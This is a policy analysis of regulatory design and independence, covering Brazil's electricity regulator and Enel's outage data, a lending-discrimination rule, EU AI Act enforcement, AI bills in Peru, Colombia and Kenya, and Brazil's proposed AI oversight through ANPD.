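Enel calculates the figures itself and may leave out emergencies such as severe storms. If a distributor exceeds its limit for three years running, it can lose its concession. Enel stayed just inside the limit by excluding more and more hours:

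| Average hours without power per customer | Limit | Official figure | Hours excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9.94 | 9.88 | 4.39 |
| 2022 | 9.63 | 9.60 | 7.68 |
| 2023 | 9.19 | 9.00 | 21.42 |
| 2024 | 9.14 | 9.13 | 16.68 |

Aneel opened an inspection in March 2023 and found that Enel had treated periods of 2 to 11 days as single emergencies, which helped them reach the required severity. Enel had also blamed wind or lightning for outages in places where weather reports showed only a moderate breeze or no lightning.

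Enel filed its defence in May 2024, but Aneel's inspectors didn't finish analysing it until 25 August 2025. They rejected many of the exclusions despite the defence. Six days before the inspectors finished, Aneel had recommended renewing Enel's concession for another 30 years. Aneel never opened an inspection of the 2023 and 2024 figures as a whole, which it blamed on a lack of staff and money.

A gap in an otherwise precise rule made the delay worse. Aneel has a formula for how many customer-hours of lost power make an emergency, but the inspectors and Enel disagreed about the period over which to add them up. The inspectors first looked at each hour separately. When Enel objected, they switched to 12-hour periods, and Enel objected again. Aneel doesn't expect to finish clarifying the rule until the first half of 2027.

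The auditors' questions had some effect. Aneel explicitly told Enel to show that it had recalculated its figures only in February 2026, after the auditors got involved. TCU ruled that Aneel had breached its duties by taking too long over one inspection and not carrying out others, and warned the energy ministry that the recommendation to renew rested on doubtful data. But it didn't find that Enel had manipulated the figures, because Aneel had never settled what the correct ones were. It also declined to order new inspections or do the calculation itself, since its job was to supervise the regulator, not to replace it.

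The audit court has not always been so restrained. In *A Agência Nacional de Energia Elétrica, o Tribunal de Contas da União*, Araújo (2007), a federal government lawyer, objected to the court's orders to Aneel about electricity tariffs. He argued that if both bodies can decide, companies can't know which decision will last. He thought the auditors should examine only how Aneel spends public money and leave its regulatory decisions to the ordinary courts. His worry about having two regulators is reasonable, but his solution would probably have ruled out the Enel investigation, since outage figures involve no public spending.

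TCU drew a better line in 2026. An auditor can ask whether the regulator did its work, how long it took and what evidence it had, but leaves the technical judgement to the regulator. This line may be hard to maintain in practice, because the court also monitors each renewal and can fine officials personally, so a cautious official might well treat its comments as orders.

### A credit score on trial

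The filter and software at the bank described earlier together approve 36 percent of black applicants and 54 percent of white ones. A broad standard would only prohibit unfair discrimination by lenders, whereas a fixed duty might require every lender to calculate its approval rates each year and, if one racial group's rate is below 80 percent of another's, to justify or close the gap within 90 days. American guidelines on hiring have used that 80 percent threshold since 1978. The bank's ratio is 36/54, or 67 percent, so it would have to justify or close the gap.

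The fixed duty is much faster to enforce than the broad standard. Once the bank has the data, an inspector can do the calculation in an afternoon and a judge can check it. Many lenders don't record race, so the law would also need to give them a safe way to collect it. Under the broad standard, the regulator would first have to argue about which test to use and how large a gap between racial groups matters. Under either rule, the bank could try to show that a legitimate factor, such as income, explains the difference.

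If 20,000 black people apply to the bank for loans each year and nothing legitimate explains the gap, the bank wrongly refuses 3,600 loans a year, so delaying the regulator's order for a two-year appeal would allow 7,200 wrongful refusals. Eskom can recover its missing money from later bills, but an applicant who lost the chance to buy a shop in 2027 has no similar way to recover it. The order should therefore take effect during the appeal unless a judge suspends it.

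A fixed duty wouldn't end litigation, because lawyers would argue about its definitions, as Enel did. If the law didn't say that people rejected by the filter count as applicants, the bank could report that it approves 60 percent of both groups. A court applying the broad standard could look at the whole process, including the filter. The 80 percent test can also fail a lender that treats everyone equally. If a small lender of this kind approves half of all applicants, but only 50 applicants are black, it would fail about 6 percent of the time by chance, so the test needs a minimum number of applicants.

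How quickly the duty goes out of date depends on whether it governs how a model works or what results it produces. South Africa's National Credit Act of 2005 bans unfair discrimination by lenders, as well as scoring models that use a ground such as race to sort people by risk. The second ban is easy to apply to a traditional scorecard, because someone chose each variable. A newer model might not be given an applicant's race but could infer much of it from addresses and spending, and lawyers could argue for years about whether the ban covers that. A duty based on approval rates applies whatever software the lender uses and still applies after an upgrade, whereas an order against one version of a model may be useless by the time the appeal ends. But a lender could meet this duty by approving more black applicants at higher interest rates, so the regulator would need the power to add new tests.

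A mixture of these approaches is probably best. The statute would require lenders to test their results, keep the records and hand them over, and would retain the broad ban to cover unforeseen forms of evasion. The regulator would set the threshold and the method in a published rule, and consult on changes every two years. Courts would decide whether a lender had justified its gap. The audit court could check whether the regulator had followed up every lender below 80 percent, without deciding whether any of them had discriminated.

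## What EU-style AI rules demand of a regulator

A rule requiring lenders to compare approval rates gives a regulator one test to enforce in one industry. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers uses of AI ranging from exam marking to medical devices. It relies on a chain of organisations, most of which the EU had built up over decades of regulating the safety of products such as toys and lifts. Copying the Act's risk categories, as several middle-income governments have done, is much easier than building those organisations.

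### From classification to fines

Suppose a small Portuguese company, which the Act calls the provider, makes loan-scoring software and sells it to a bank.

The provider first decides whether its own system is high-risk. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, along with hiring, exam marking, decisions on welfare benefits and some police work. A provider can argue that a listed system is exempt because it only does a minor preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as credit-scoring systems do. The national authority can check the provider's reasons and reclassify the system.

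The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For loan software, the provider does the assessment itself and signs a declaration. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, examine some biometric systems and AI in products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices.

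The provider then enters the system in a database run by the European Commission and can start selling it. No official has tested the software at this point, so oversight depends heavily on market surveillance, the checks that national authorities make afterwards. An authority can demand documents and training data, and even source code if it can't otherwise establish whether the system complies. If the software causes a serious incident, which can include a breach of anti-discrimination law, the provider must report it within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption to infrastructure such as the power grid.

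| Step | Who acts | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Provider; national authority can overrule it | Officials who understand lending, hiring and so on |
| Conformity assessment | Provider or notified body | Technical standards, and an authority that vets the assessors |
| Registration | Provider, and public bodies that use the system | A database, and some way to find systems missing from it |
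| Market surveillance | National authority; for banks, normally the financial supervisor | Inspectors who can run their own tests |
| Incident reports | Provider reports to national authority | Staff who can respond within days |
| Fines | National authority or court | Lawyers, and courts that decide reasonably fast |

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses, and €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches. The higher figure applies to large companies. But each country decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies, so a welfare ministry may face no fine for using software that would get a bank fined millions of euros.

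### How independent the authorities must be

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". They must also have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Governments must report to the Commission every two years on the authorities' funding and staffing.

The AI Act sets a weaker standard of independence than the EU's data protection law, which gives the heads of data protection authorities terms of at least four years, protects them from dismissal except for serious misconduct, and requires each authority to have a separate public budget. The AI Act requires none of this for most market surveillance authorities, so a government can give the job to part of a ministry. The exception is AI used in policing, border control and the courts, where the supervisor must be the data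 protection authority or an equally independent body.

Copying the EU AI Act's general clause on independence would give a country's regulator very little formal independence. The country's own law would have to provide fixed terms, protected budgets and limits on dismissal.

### The Commission's powers, and its 36 staff

The Commission enforces the rules for developers of general-purpose models, so national authorities don't have to. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

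The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Even so, most middle-income countries probably couldn't hire 36 people to work only on advanced models.

### A timetable that slipped

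In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package to simplify the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains, only six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed those rules by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and by a year for AI in regulated products. It also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

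| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most dangerous uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on national authorities, notified bodies and general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans from the Omnibus; transparency rules for some older systems that generate content |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme) in each country |
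| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act, which makes compliance easier for companies to show and for inspectors to check. The Commission asked the European standards organisations for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers should manage quality.

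Some governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Germany's law, with its 100 proposed posts, was still a draft in early 2026. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August 2026 that Denmark still hadn't named a national supervisor, although rules on chatbots and manipulated images had begun to apply four days earlier. The European Parliament's briefing lists setting up national governance among the problems the Omnibus was meant to address. Denmark is rich and has one of the world's most digital governments, so a lack of money alone can't explain the delays. Dividing responsibilities between ministries and existing regulators is slow political work anywhere, and a country with fewer specialists should allow more time for it than the EU did.

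### What a copy leaves out

A country can copy the Act's list of high-risk uses in a few pages, but enforcing the list depends partly on things outside the text.

The first gap is in standards. An inspector can do little with a rule that training data must be representative until someone has written down how to measure it. Countries can borrow international standards, and Peru tells public bodies to follow ISO/IEC 42001 when they develop AI. But that standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work and doesn't specify how big a gap in approval rates between racial groups is acceptable.

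Without accredited assessors, the regulator has to examine biometric systems itself or rely on the maker's claims about them. It also works alone, whereas European authorities share a scientific panel and alert each other when one finds a dangerous system. When European courts disagree about what the Act means, the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Judges in Lima or Nairobi could consult its rulings, but there will be few for years.

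The Commission is the hardest part of the EU system to replace. It can threaten an American developer with the loss of a market of 450 million people, which no single African or Andean country can match. It can also sue a member state that fails to set up its authorities. That partly solves the commitment problem, because a government that denies its AI regulator resources has to answer to an institution it doesn't control, whereas nobody outside Peru can take Peru's government to court for doing the same.

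### Reasons to copy anyway

European lawyers spent years on the Act's definitions, and a small ministry would struggle to write better ones alone. It can also use the existing guidance and commentary on them. However, the Act is only partly tested. The product-safety system it builds on is old and works fairly well, but the rules for hiring and credit, which other countries most want to copy, haven't yet applied anywhere in the EU.

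Access to the European market is a weaker reason to adopt EU-style rules than it looks. A Kenyan company that sells hiring software in Spain must meet the EU's rules regardless of Kenyan law. Matching rules in Kenya would save it some paperwork, but the EU doesn't have to accept a Kenyan assessment unless the two sides sign an agreement. Suppose 1,000 local companies make high-risk systems and 50 of them export to Europe. If compliance costs US$20,000 per company and matching rules save each exporter US$5,000, the exporters save US$250,000 in total while the other 950 companies spend US$19 million. The rules may well be worth that cost, but only if they protect people at home.

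The best reason to copy the EU's rules is to protect people at home. A legal right to an explanation or to human review can be useful even where the regulator is weak, because someone refused a loan can take the bank to court, possibly with a rights group's help. This suggests copying the bans, the individual rights and a short list of high-risk uses first. Conformity assessments can wait until there are standards and people to apply them.

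### The Brussels effect, so far

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford used the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad. Companies may follow them everywhere because running two versions of a product is expensive, and other governments may copy them. In 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued that parts of it were likely to spread in both ways.

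Governments have copied the categories much more than the enforcement. The most developed proposals in Peru, Colombia and Kenya all sort AI by risk:

| | Peru | Colombia | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Bill died in June 2026; a similar one followed in July | Senate bill, awaiting second reading in August 2026 |
| Risk tiers | Prohibited, high, acceptable | Four levels, including prohibited and high | Unacceptable, high, limited, minimal |
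| Authority | Digital secretariat in the prime minister's office | New authority led by the science ministry | New AI Commissioner |
| Independence | None from the government | Little, since a ministry leads it | Independent in its functions, but the president can remove the commissioner on a minister's advice |
| Funding | Existing budgets only | Expert advisers to work unpaid | Parliament's vote, grants and donations |

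Brazil is still debating a risk-based AI bill. South Africa has withdrawn a draft policy that proposed new AI bodies, and India has chosen to rely on ministries and existing regulators instead of an EU-style law.

It is harder to tell whether companies apply the EU's rules worldwide. If they change the models themselves to satisfy the Commission, Kenyans will get safer models without Kenya passing any law. But a Nairobi bank that builds its own loan software has no reason to follow European rules, so a national law would make the most difference to local uses of AI.

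### Peru's regulator without fines

Peru has had an AI law since 2023, and its implementing regulation took effect on 22 January 2026 (Osterling, *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, 2026). The regulation, *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, 2025), resembles EU rules at first glance. It bans manipulative systems and mass surveillance without a legal basis, and it treats hiring, credit scoring, access to welfare programmes and much of healthcare as high-risk.

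Peru's AI authority is the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office. It can request information, issue guidelines and give binding opinions on what the rules mean. When it finds a breach, it has to refer the case to another body, such as the consumer protection agency, the data protection authority (itself inside the justice ministry) or, for officials, the national comptroller. A bill filed in Peru's Congress would let sector regulators punish breaches of the AI law under their own rules.

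Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's impact before using it, but for private companies the assessment is optional. The secretariat encourages companies to do it by offering "recognitions", presumably some kind of award. Since September 2026, a large Peruvian bank using the loan software has had to tell customers what the system does, keep records of its logic and data, and have trained staff who can overrule it, but it doesn't have to check in advance whether the system discriminates.

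The secretariat also has to promote AI, and it runs a national centre that helps public bodies design and train their own systems. It could therefore end up supervising a welfare system that it helped to build, on behalf of a prime minister who wants the system to succeed. The decree requires it to do all of this without extra money from the Treasury. The secretariat may be quite useful as an inexpensive office for advising ministries, but it isn't an independent regulator.

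### Colombia's repeated failures

Colombia's Congress has let two general AI bills die in about a year. The first drew on the EU Act. The second merged more than 13 proposals. President Gustavo Petro asked Congress to treat it as urgent, but it expired without a vote on 19 June 2026, according to Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular* (2026). That bill would have let only a judge authorise live facial recognition in public places, in urgent cases such as a search for a missing person.

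Colombia's science ministry would have led the new authority. In its summary of the bill, the ministry said the authority would coordinate AI policy, classify risks, issue guidelines and run sandboxes (MinCiencias 2025). Each new government takes control of a ministry-led authority. If Congress had passed the bill in June, the new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, would have gained control within weeks.

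A replacement bill, 025 of 2026, was waiting for rapporteurs in early August, according to Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC, Edición No. 16* (2026). Lawyers interviewed for Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) said the bill largely repeats the old text, and one expected the new government not to support it as it stands.

The technology industry had asked Congress to drop the second bill. *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* (Lozano, 2026) reports the industry's argument that 91.8 percent of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and only 2.4 percent of those use AI. The low rate of use rather weakens that argument, because a law on AI would cost the other 97.6 percent nothing, though it might discourage some of them from starting to use it. The industry's request doesn't prove that lobbying defeated the bill, since Colombian bills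 expire automatically if they run out of time.

### Kenya's commissioner

Kenya's bill is the most ambitious of the three. It borrows heavily from the EU Act, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026). The bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026, and Mzalendo's tracking page, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, still listed it as awaiting a second reading at the end of August.

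The appointment process in Kenya's AI bill is better than that of many existing regulators. As the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) explains, the Public Service Commission would publish a shortlist, interview candidates and send the president three names in order of merit. Parliament would have to approve the president's choice. The commissioner would serve five years and could serve five more.

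Other parts of the bill would undo much of this independence. The president could remove the commissioner for incompetence on the recommendation of a cabinet secretary, Kenya's equivalent of a minister. The same cabinet secretary would make the regulations on classifying systems and on appeals. The office could also accept gifts and donations. The bill should ban it from taking them from AI companies, but parliament's digest mentions no such ban.

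The bill also copies the EU's risk tiers without the institutions around them. The EU divides the work among providers, notified bodies, standards organisations, national authorities and the Commission. Kenya's commissioner would write the standards, assess high-risk systems, audit them, keep the register, investigate complaints, run sandboxes and teach the public about AI. The high-risk tier is far wider than Europe's. The EU lists particular uses, such as credit scoring, while Kenya's definition covers systems "used in critical sectors", including finance, farming and education. Read literally, this would make a bank's chatbot high-risk even if it only gave out branch opening hours.

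The penalties are too small for the task. The maximum fine on conviction is 5 million shillings, roughly US$40,000, which a multinational would barely notice, though the two-year prison sentence might worry a local manager more. A smaller office with a narrower list of systems and larger fines would be more likely to work. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that some critics think any such law is premature, but a narrower bill would answer much of that objection.

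### What happened to Brazil

Countries that regulate American technology companies also have to think about American tariffs. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US government to investigate foreign practices it considers unfair to American business and retaliate against them. It opened a case against Brazil on 15 July 2025 over digital trade and electronic payments, along with tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation.

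Exactly a year later, the US trade representative's office announced a 25 percent tariff on Brazilian goods. It had held hearings, received more than 360 comments on the proposed tariffs and negotiated with Brazil without reaching a settlement (USTR, 2026). The tariff applies to all Brazilian products except those on two exemption lists and those already under some other US tariffs (EY, 2026).

The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, accused Brazil of "punishing U.S. technology companies for refusing to censor political speech", a reference to social media. Brazil's AI bill wasn't among the stated reasons, so the case can't show that an AI law alone would bring tariffs. It does show that the United States will use trade in goods to fight digital rules, and that a year of pressure didn't make Brazil concede enough to avoid the tariff. In *Trump Admin Claims That Brazil’s Efforts to Fight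 Misinformation on Social Media*, the advocacy group Public Citizen described the tariffs as a favour to the heads of large technology companies and expected more cases like this one against other countries.

Tariffs like these would give a government a new motive to interfere with an AI regulator. Suppose the regulator plans to fine an American developer US$10 million, and the country sells US$8 billion of goods a year to the United States. A 25 percent tariff on all those goods would come to US$2 billion a year if sales stayed the same, 200 times the fine. Farmers and manufacturers would ask the minister to stop the regulator, and the minister might reasonably agree.

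A regulator can lower this risk by starting with the local banks, employers and ministries that use AI. It has the most power over them, and an order to a Brazilian bank to fix its loan software is much harder to present as an attack on American business, even if an American company built the underlying model. For dangers in the models themselves, the regulator could ask developers for the safety documents they already have to give the Commission. A developer would find it awkward to refuse, and the regulator could use what it learned to warn local users or tell them to stop using a particular model.

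## Brazil's data protection agency as AI regulator

In Brazil, sector regulators would oversee AI in their own industries, so the central bank would probably deal with a bank that had faulty loan software. Employers have no such regulator for their hiring software, and someone also has to keep the sector regulators' rules consistent. Two bills before Congress would give both jobs to the data protection agency, ANPD, but they differ on whether ministers should have authority over it.

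### From the presidency to an agency

ANPD opened in November 2020 as part of the presidency. President Jair Bolsonaro chose its first five directors, three of whom had military backgrounds. Being part of the presidency was awkward for an agency that has to investigate how the government uses people's tax, health and welfare records. ANPD became a separate legal entity in 2022 and moved under the justice ministry in 2023.

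ANPD's present status comes from Law 15.352. Under the official text, *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (Imprensa Nacional, 2026), ANPD has autonomy in its decisions, administration and finances, and future directors will be appointed under the same rules as directors of other federal agencies. The law also let the sitting directors finish their terms, which India's 2000 overhaul of its telecom regulator, TRAI, did not.

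ANPD now has about as much formal independence as Aneel or Anatel. But it is still attached to the justice ministry, and the president decides its internal structure by decree. Its financial autonomy is mostly nominal, because it collects no levy and the government can freeze its budget like any other agency's.

### Two hundred empty posts

The law gave ANPD 200 posts for data protection specialists and 18 appointed posts by converting 797 vacant administrative clerk posts in the social security, health and labour services. The clerk posts required only secondary education, whereas the specialists need a degree and earn far more. Because total pay for the new posts could not exceed that for the old ones, each new post replaced between three and four clerk posts.

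The costs balance only on paper, because the 797 clerical posts were vacant and cost the Treasury nothing, whereas salaries for 200 specialists would add about R$46 million a year. The constitution requires money in the budget before an agency hires anyone, and candidates must pass a public examination that includes a compulsory training course. A government can therefore take credit for creating the specialist posts and leave them empty for years.

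All 200 permanent posts were vacant when the law took effect, and it is unclear how many ANPD had filled by December 2026. Until it fills them, ANPD has to rely on seconded officials and people in appointed posts, who have no security of tenure. The law created 26 more appointed posts, making 44 in all. It also lets officials who were already on secondment at ANPD stay without new permission from their home bodies. This should make it harder for a ministry to remove an investigator by declining to renew her secondment, but it doesn't give her a permanent post at ANPD.

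The specialists will be able to close premises, seize equipment and call in the police if someone obstructs them. But the law describes their work as protecting personal data, and some AI systems, such as software that monitors a dam, may use none. An AI law should add AI to that description, or companies might challenge inspections of such systems.

ANPD must also enforce a new law on children's safety online, which covers social networks, games and other digital services that children are likely to use. That law took effect on 17 March 2026, 20 days after the law that created the posts. If ANPD filled every specialist post and divided the staff equally between data protection, child safety and AI, it would have 67 people for AI. Germany's draft law proposed 100, and Brazil has more than twice Germany's population. Sector regulators would do part of the work in Brazil, but they are short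 of staff too.

### What the Senate's bill would require

The Senate passed bill 2338/2023, the main AI bill, on 10 December 2024. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the committee handling it had received almost 200 amendments and approved the text after a deal between the parties.

The bill sorts AI systems by their risk to people's lives and rights. It bans those that pose an "excessive" risk, such as state systems that score citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, university admissions and access to public services, must meet strict requirements, such as an impact assessment. Other systems have lighter requirements. A regulator can reclassify a system if it disagrees with the company's risk assessment, and can add new uses to the high-risk list.

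Fines could reach 2 percent of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million (about US$9 million) per breach. The ceiling lowers the maximum fine for any company with revenue above R$2.5 billion. A bank with revenue of R$100 billion would pay at most 0.05 percent of its revenue per breach, while the EU's 3 percent would come to R$3 billion. Regulators could also suspend an AI system, which would probably worry such a bank more than the fine.

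In *Opinião Legal sobre a Coordenação Regulatória no PL 2.338*, a legal opinion for the research group Data Privacy Brasil, Palma (2025) doubts that fines deter much in Brazil. She points out that companies are unlikely to be caught and that the state collects only a tiny part of the fines it imposes.

ANPD would coordinate the system and write general rules that bind everyone in it. Sector regulators would write the detailed rules for their industries and enforce them. As residual regulator, ANPD would also write and enforce detailed rules wherever no sector regulator has authority.

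Palma defends this division because AI has such varied uses, including monitoring dams, reading medical tests and controlling motorway traffic. She thinks no single "super-agency" could have the expertise or the budget for all of them, and that companies would be quite likely to capture such an agency. That is plausible, but dividing the work also risks capture, since a company that already gets on well with its sector regulator can keep dealing with it.

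Palma also argues that ANPD should not rank above the other regulators. That leaves unclear whose rule would prevail if, say, ANPD's general rule on testing clashed with the central bank's rule for lenders. To resolve such conflicts, she proposes a shared calendar of planned rules, joint decisions and a formal procedure for settling disputes, while the government proposes a council of ministers.

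### A council above the regulator

Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that create or reorganise bodies in the federal executive. The Senate's bill did not come from the president, so a court might have struck down the parts that gave ANPD its new role. According to CGI.br (2026), Brazil's internet steering committee, the government sent Congress bill 6237/2025 in December 2025 to avoid this problem. The president had to send a bill for this reason, but he could have copied the Senate's arrangement and left ANPD at the top.

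Under the bill text reproduced by Marques Junior (2025), the highest body would be a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence. Its members would be the head of ANPD and the heads of up to five ministries, which the bill doesn't name.

| | Bill 2338/2023 (Senate) | Bill 6237/2025 (president) |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the system | ANPD | Council of up to five ministers and ANPD's head |
| General rules | ANPD | ANPD, carrying out the council's guidelines |
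| Rules for one industry | Sector regulator | Sector regulator, also under the council's guidelines |
| Uses with no sector regulator | ANPD | ANPD |
| Advice from outside | Two advisory bodies | Two advisory committees, with members the government selects |

With five ministers on the council, ANPD would hold one of six seats. Under the bill, the council would write its own rules of procedure.

It is unclear how tightly the council's guidelines would bind ANPD, because the wording varies. One article requires ANPD and the sector regulators to "implement" the guidelines, another to take them into account, and a third to "observe" them when relaxing or waiving companies' duties. This mixes the strict wording of India's telecoms law with the looser wording of South Africa's, and courts would have to decide how binding the guidelines are.

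The bill's 14 articles create no posts at ANPD and give it no money. They also impose few duties on companies, so the government presumably expects Congress to combine the bill with the Senate's bill.

### Adding a high-risk use

Suppose a children's charity wants to add AI companion apps for teenagers to the high-risk list, and no existing category covers them. Under the government's bill, the process would go like this:

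| Step | Who acts | How ministers could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | ANPD, a sector regulator or the council | The council can demand a review or issue discouraging guidelines |
| Impact study and public participation | ANPD | Ministries can submit comments |
| Consultation within the system | Sector regulators, the council and the advisory committees | Ministers can object, but their opinion isn't binding |
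| Decision | ANPD, as residual regulator | The government can name a sector regulator for these apps instead |
| Exemptions from duties | ANPD | The council can issue guidelines on when to grant them |

The charity could ask for the change but couldn't formally propose it. ANPD would have to consider how likely and serious the harm is, including harm to children's development, and whether the harm could be repaired. If ANPD added the apps to the list, it would have to give companies time to adapt and avoid overburdening them.

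Ministers couldn't make or veto this decision, but they could demand a review. That power could even be useful, because it would stop ANPD from ignoring a problem that companies would prefer it to ignore.

The last two steps are more worrying. The government would decide by decree which bodies count as sector regulators. It could assign companion apps to a ministry that wants to promote Brazilian software, and ANPD would lose the decision. The same could happen with hiring software if the government named the labour ministry as its regulator. Or ministers could let ANPD put companion apps on the list, then issue a guideline favouring exemptions for young companies, which might cover most of the apps' makers. The apps would then officially be high-risk, but most of their makers would have few extra duties.

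The Senate's bill would also leave the final decision to ANPD or a sector regulator, but without a ministerial council to issue guidelines, so it protects ANPD's independence better. Sector regulators could still resist ANPD, and some of them are under ministers' control, since the bill's definition covers any federal executive body that regulates a sector.

### For and against the council

The ministers of management, communications and justice argued for the council in a memorandum to the president, saying that the state has to encourage AI while curbing its harms, and must coordinate its various bodies to do both. Much of the council's proposed work is political, covering training, job losses and industrial policy, which a data protection agency has no mandate to decide. Ministers could also settle disputes between regulators of equal rank. Brazil has had a similar council for energy since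 the late 1990s, and the petroleum regulator, ANP, carries out the policy set through it.

The same council would guide both the promotion and the regulation of AI, which is a problem because a minister who has promised a new AI industry would help write the guidelines for policing it. A minister whose department uses a fraud-detection system that ANPD should be inspecting might also help write them. The bill's clause on high-risk public-sector systems lets ANPD ask the department for explanations and issue recommendations, but doesn't mention orders.

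The council would also work less openly than ANPD. It would have to consult the other bodies in the system before approving guidelines, but it could ignore their advice. ANPD would also have to consult them before issuing general rules, and it would have to publish an impact study and its analysis of the comments. A company seeking a favour might therefore prefer to pursue it through a ministerial guideline rather than an ANPD rule.

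The guidelines would apply to sector regulators' work on AI as well as to ANPD's, so ministers would gain influence over agencies such as Anatel and Aneel. As AI spreads through telephone networks and the power grid, the guidelines could affect more of what those agencies do.

Congress could keep the useful parts of the council by limiting it to promotion, employment and disputes between regulators. If Congress also wants ministers to guide regulation, it should require them to publish drafts for comment, and bar them from issuing guidelines on the supervision of their own departments. The law, rather than a decree, should name the sector regulators.

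### Who spoke at the hearings

The Chamber of Deputies, Congress's lower house, set up a special committee on the Senate's bill in May 2025. *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025), written for Data Privacy Brasil, records who spoke at the 11 hearings with outside guests between June and September.

| Sector | Average share of speakers | Share at the hearing on governance |
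|---|---|---|
| Companies | 33.1% | 28.6% |
| Government | 27.7% | 57.1% |
| Civil society | 21.6% | 14.3% |
| Academics and technical experts | 17.6% | 0% |

(The study gives 15 percent for academics and technical experts, but its figures for the individual hearings average 17.6, which also brings the total to 100.)

These averages give each hearing equal weight and hide large differences between them. Two-thirds of the speakers on competitiveness came from companies and none came from civil society, which had no speakers at four hearings in total. But 80 percent of the speakers at the second hearing on copyright came from civil society. At the hearing on governance, which dealt with how to organise AI oversight, the shares are consistent with a panel of four officials, two company representatives and one person from civil society. Four months later, the government proposed putting ministers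 in charge of this oversight.

The shares don't measure influence, since one good speaker can change a deputy's mind. Rodrigues and her colleagues also didn't check whether groups that appeared as civil society were independent of companies.

Some speakers wanted a new regulator because they feared that AI would overload existing bodies and make their powers overlap. Others thought it would be cheaper and legally safer to build on ANPD and Anatel. The staffing figures support the worry about overload, but a new regulator would also have to find staff, without ANPD's head start.

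Business speakers proposed a "safe harbour" under which companies that followed international technical standards would be presumed to comply with the law. This would save a small regulator a lot of work but give more power to the companies that help write those standards. Most technology companies opposed having to license copyrighted material before training models on it, while the cultural and publishing industries wanted to keep the bill's copyright chapter. Civil society was most active on fundamental rights, such as privacy and protection from discrimination.

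CGI.br, which brings together government, business, academics and civil society, supports the Senate's bill as a starting point but wants changes. In its note on the president's bill, it welcomed the involvement of many bodies and asked for a seat on one of the advisory committees. In the business press, Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) was much more critical, warning in May that a law meant to give companies predictability could do the opposite if Congress passed it unchanged.

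### Where the bills stand

In early June 2026 the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, hoped for a committee vote on AI regulation by 9 June and a final vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, hadn't finished his text and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

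The elections passed without a vote on the Senate's AI bill. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that on 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) reported that it was still in the Chamber on 5 November. There was no sign of a vote by early December, and Congress's working year ends on 22 December, so a vote in 2026 looks unlikely.

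Neither bill will expire when the new Congress takes office in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills that come from the Senate or the president. But the special committee will dissolve, and the new Chamber may have to appoint another committee and rapporteur.

Motta had good reason to want a deal with the Senate. If the Chamber amends the Senate's bill, the bill goes back to the senators, who can accept or reject the changes but can't write new ones. The right-wing majority that takes over the Senate in February may be reluctant to give Lula's ministers a council with power over AI regulation. That reluctance could help preserve ANPD's independence, but the new majority may equally prefer a weaker law.

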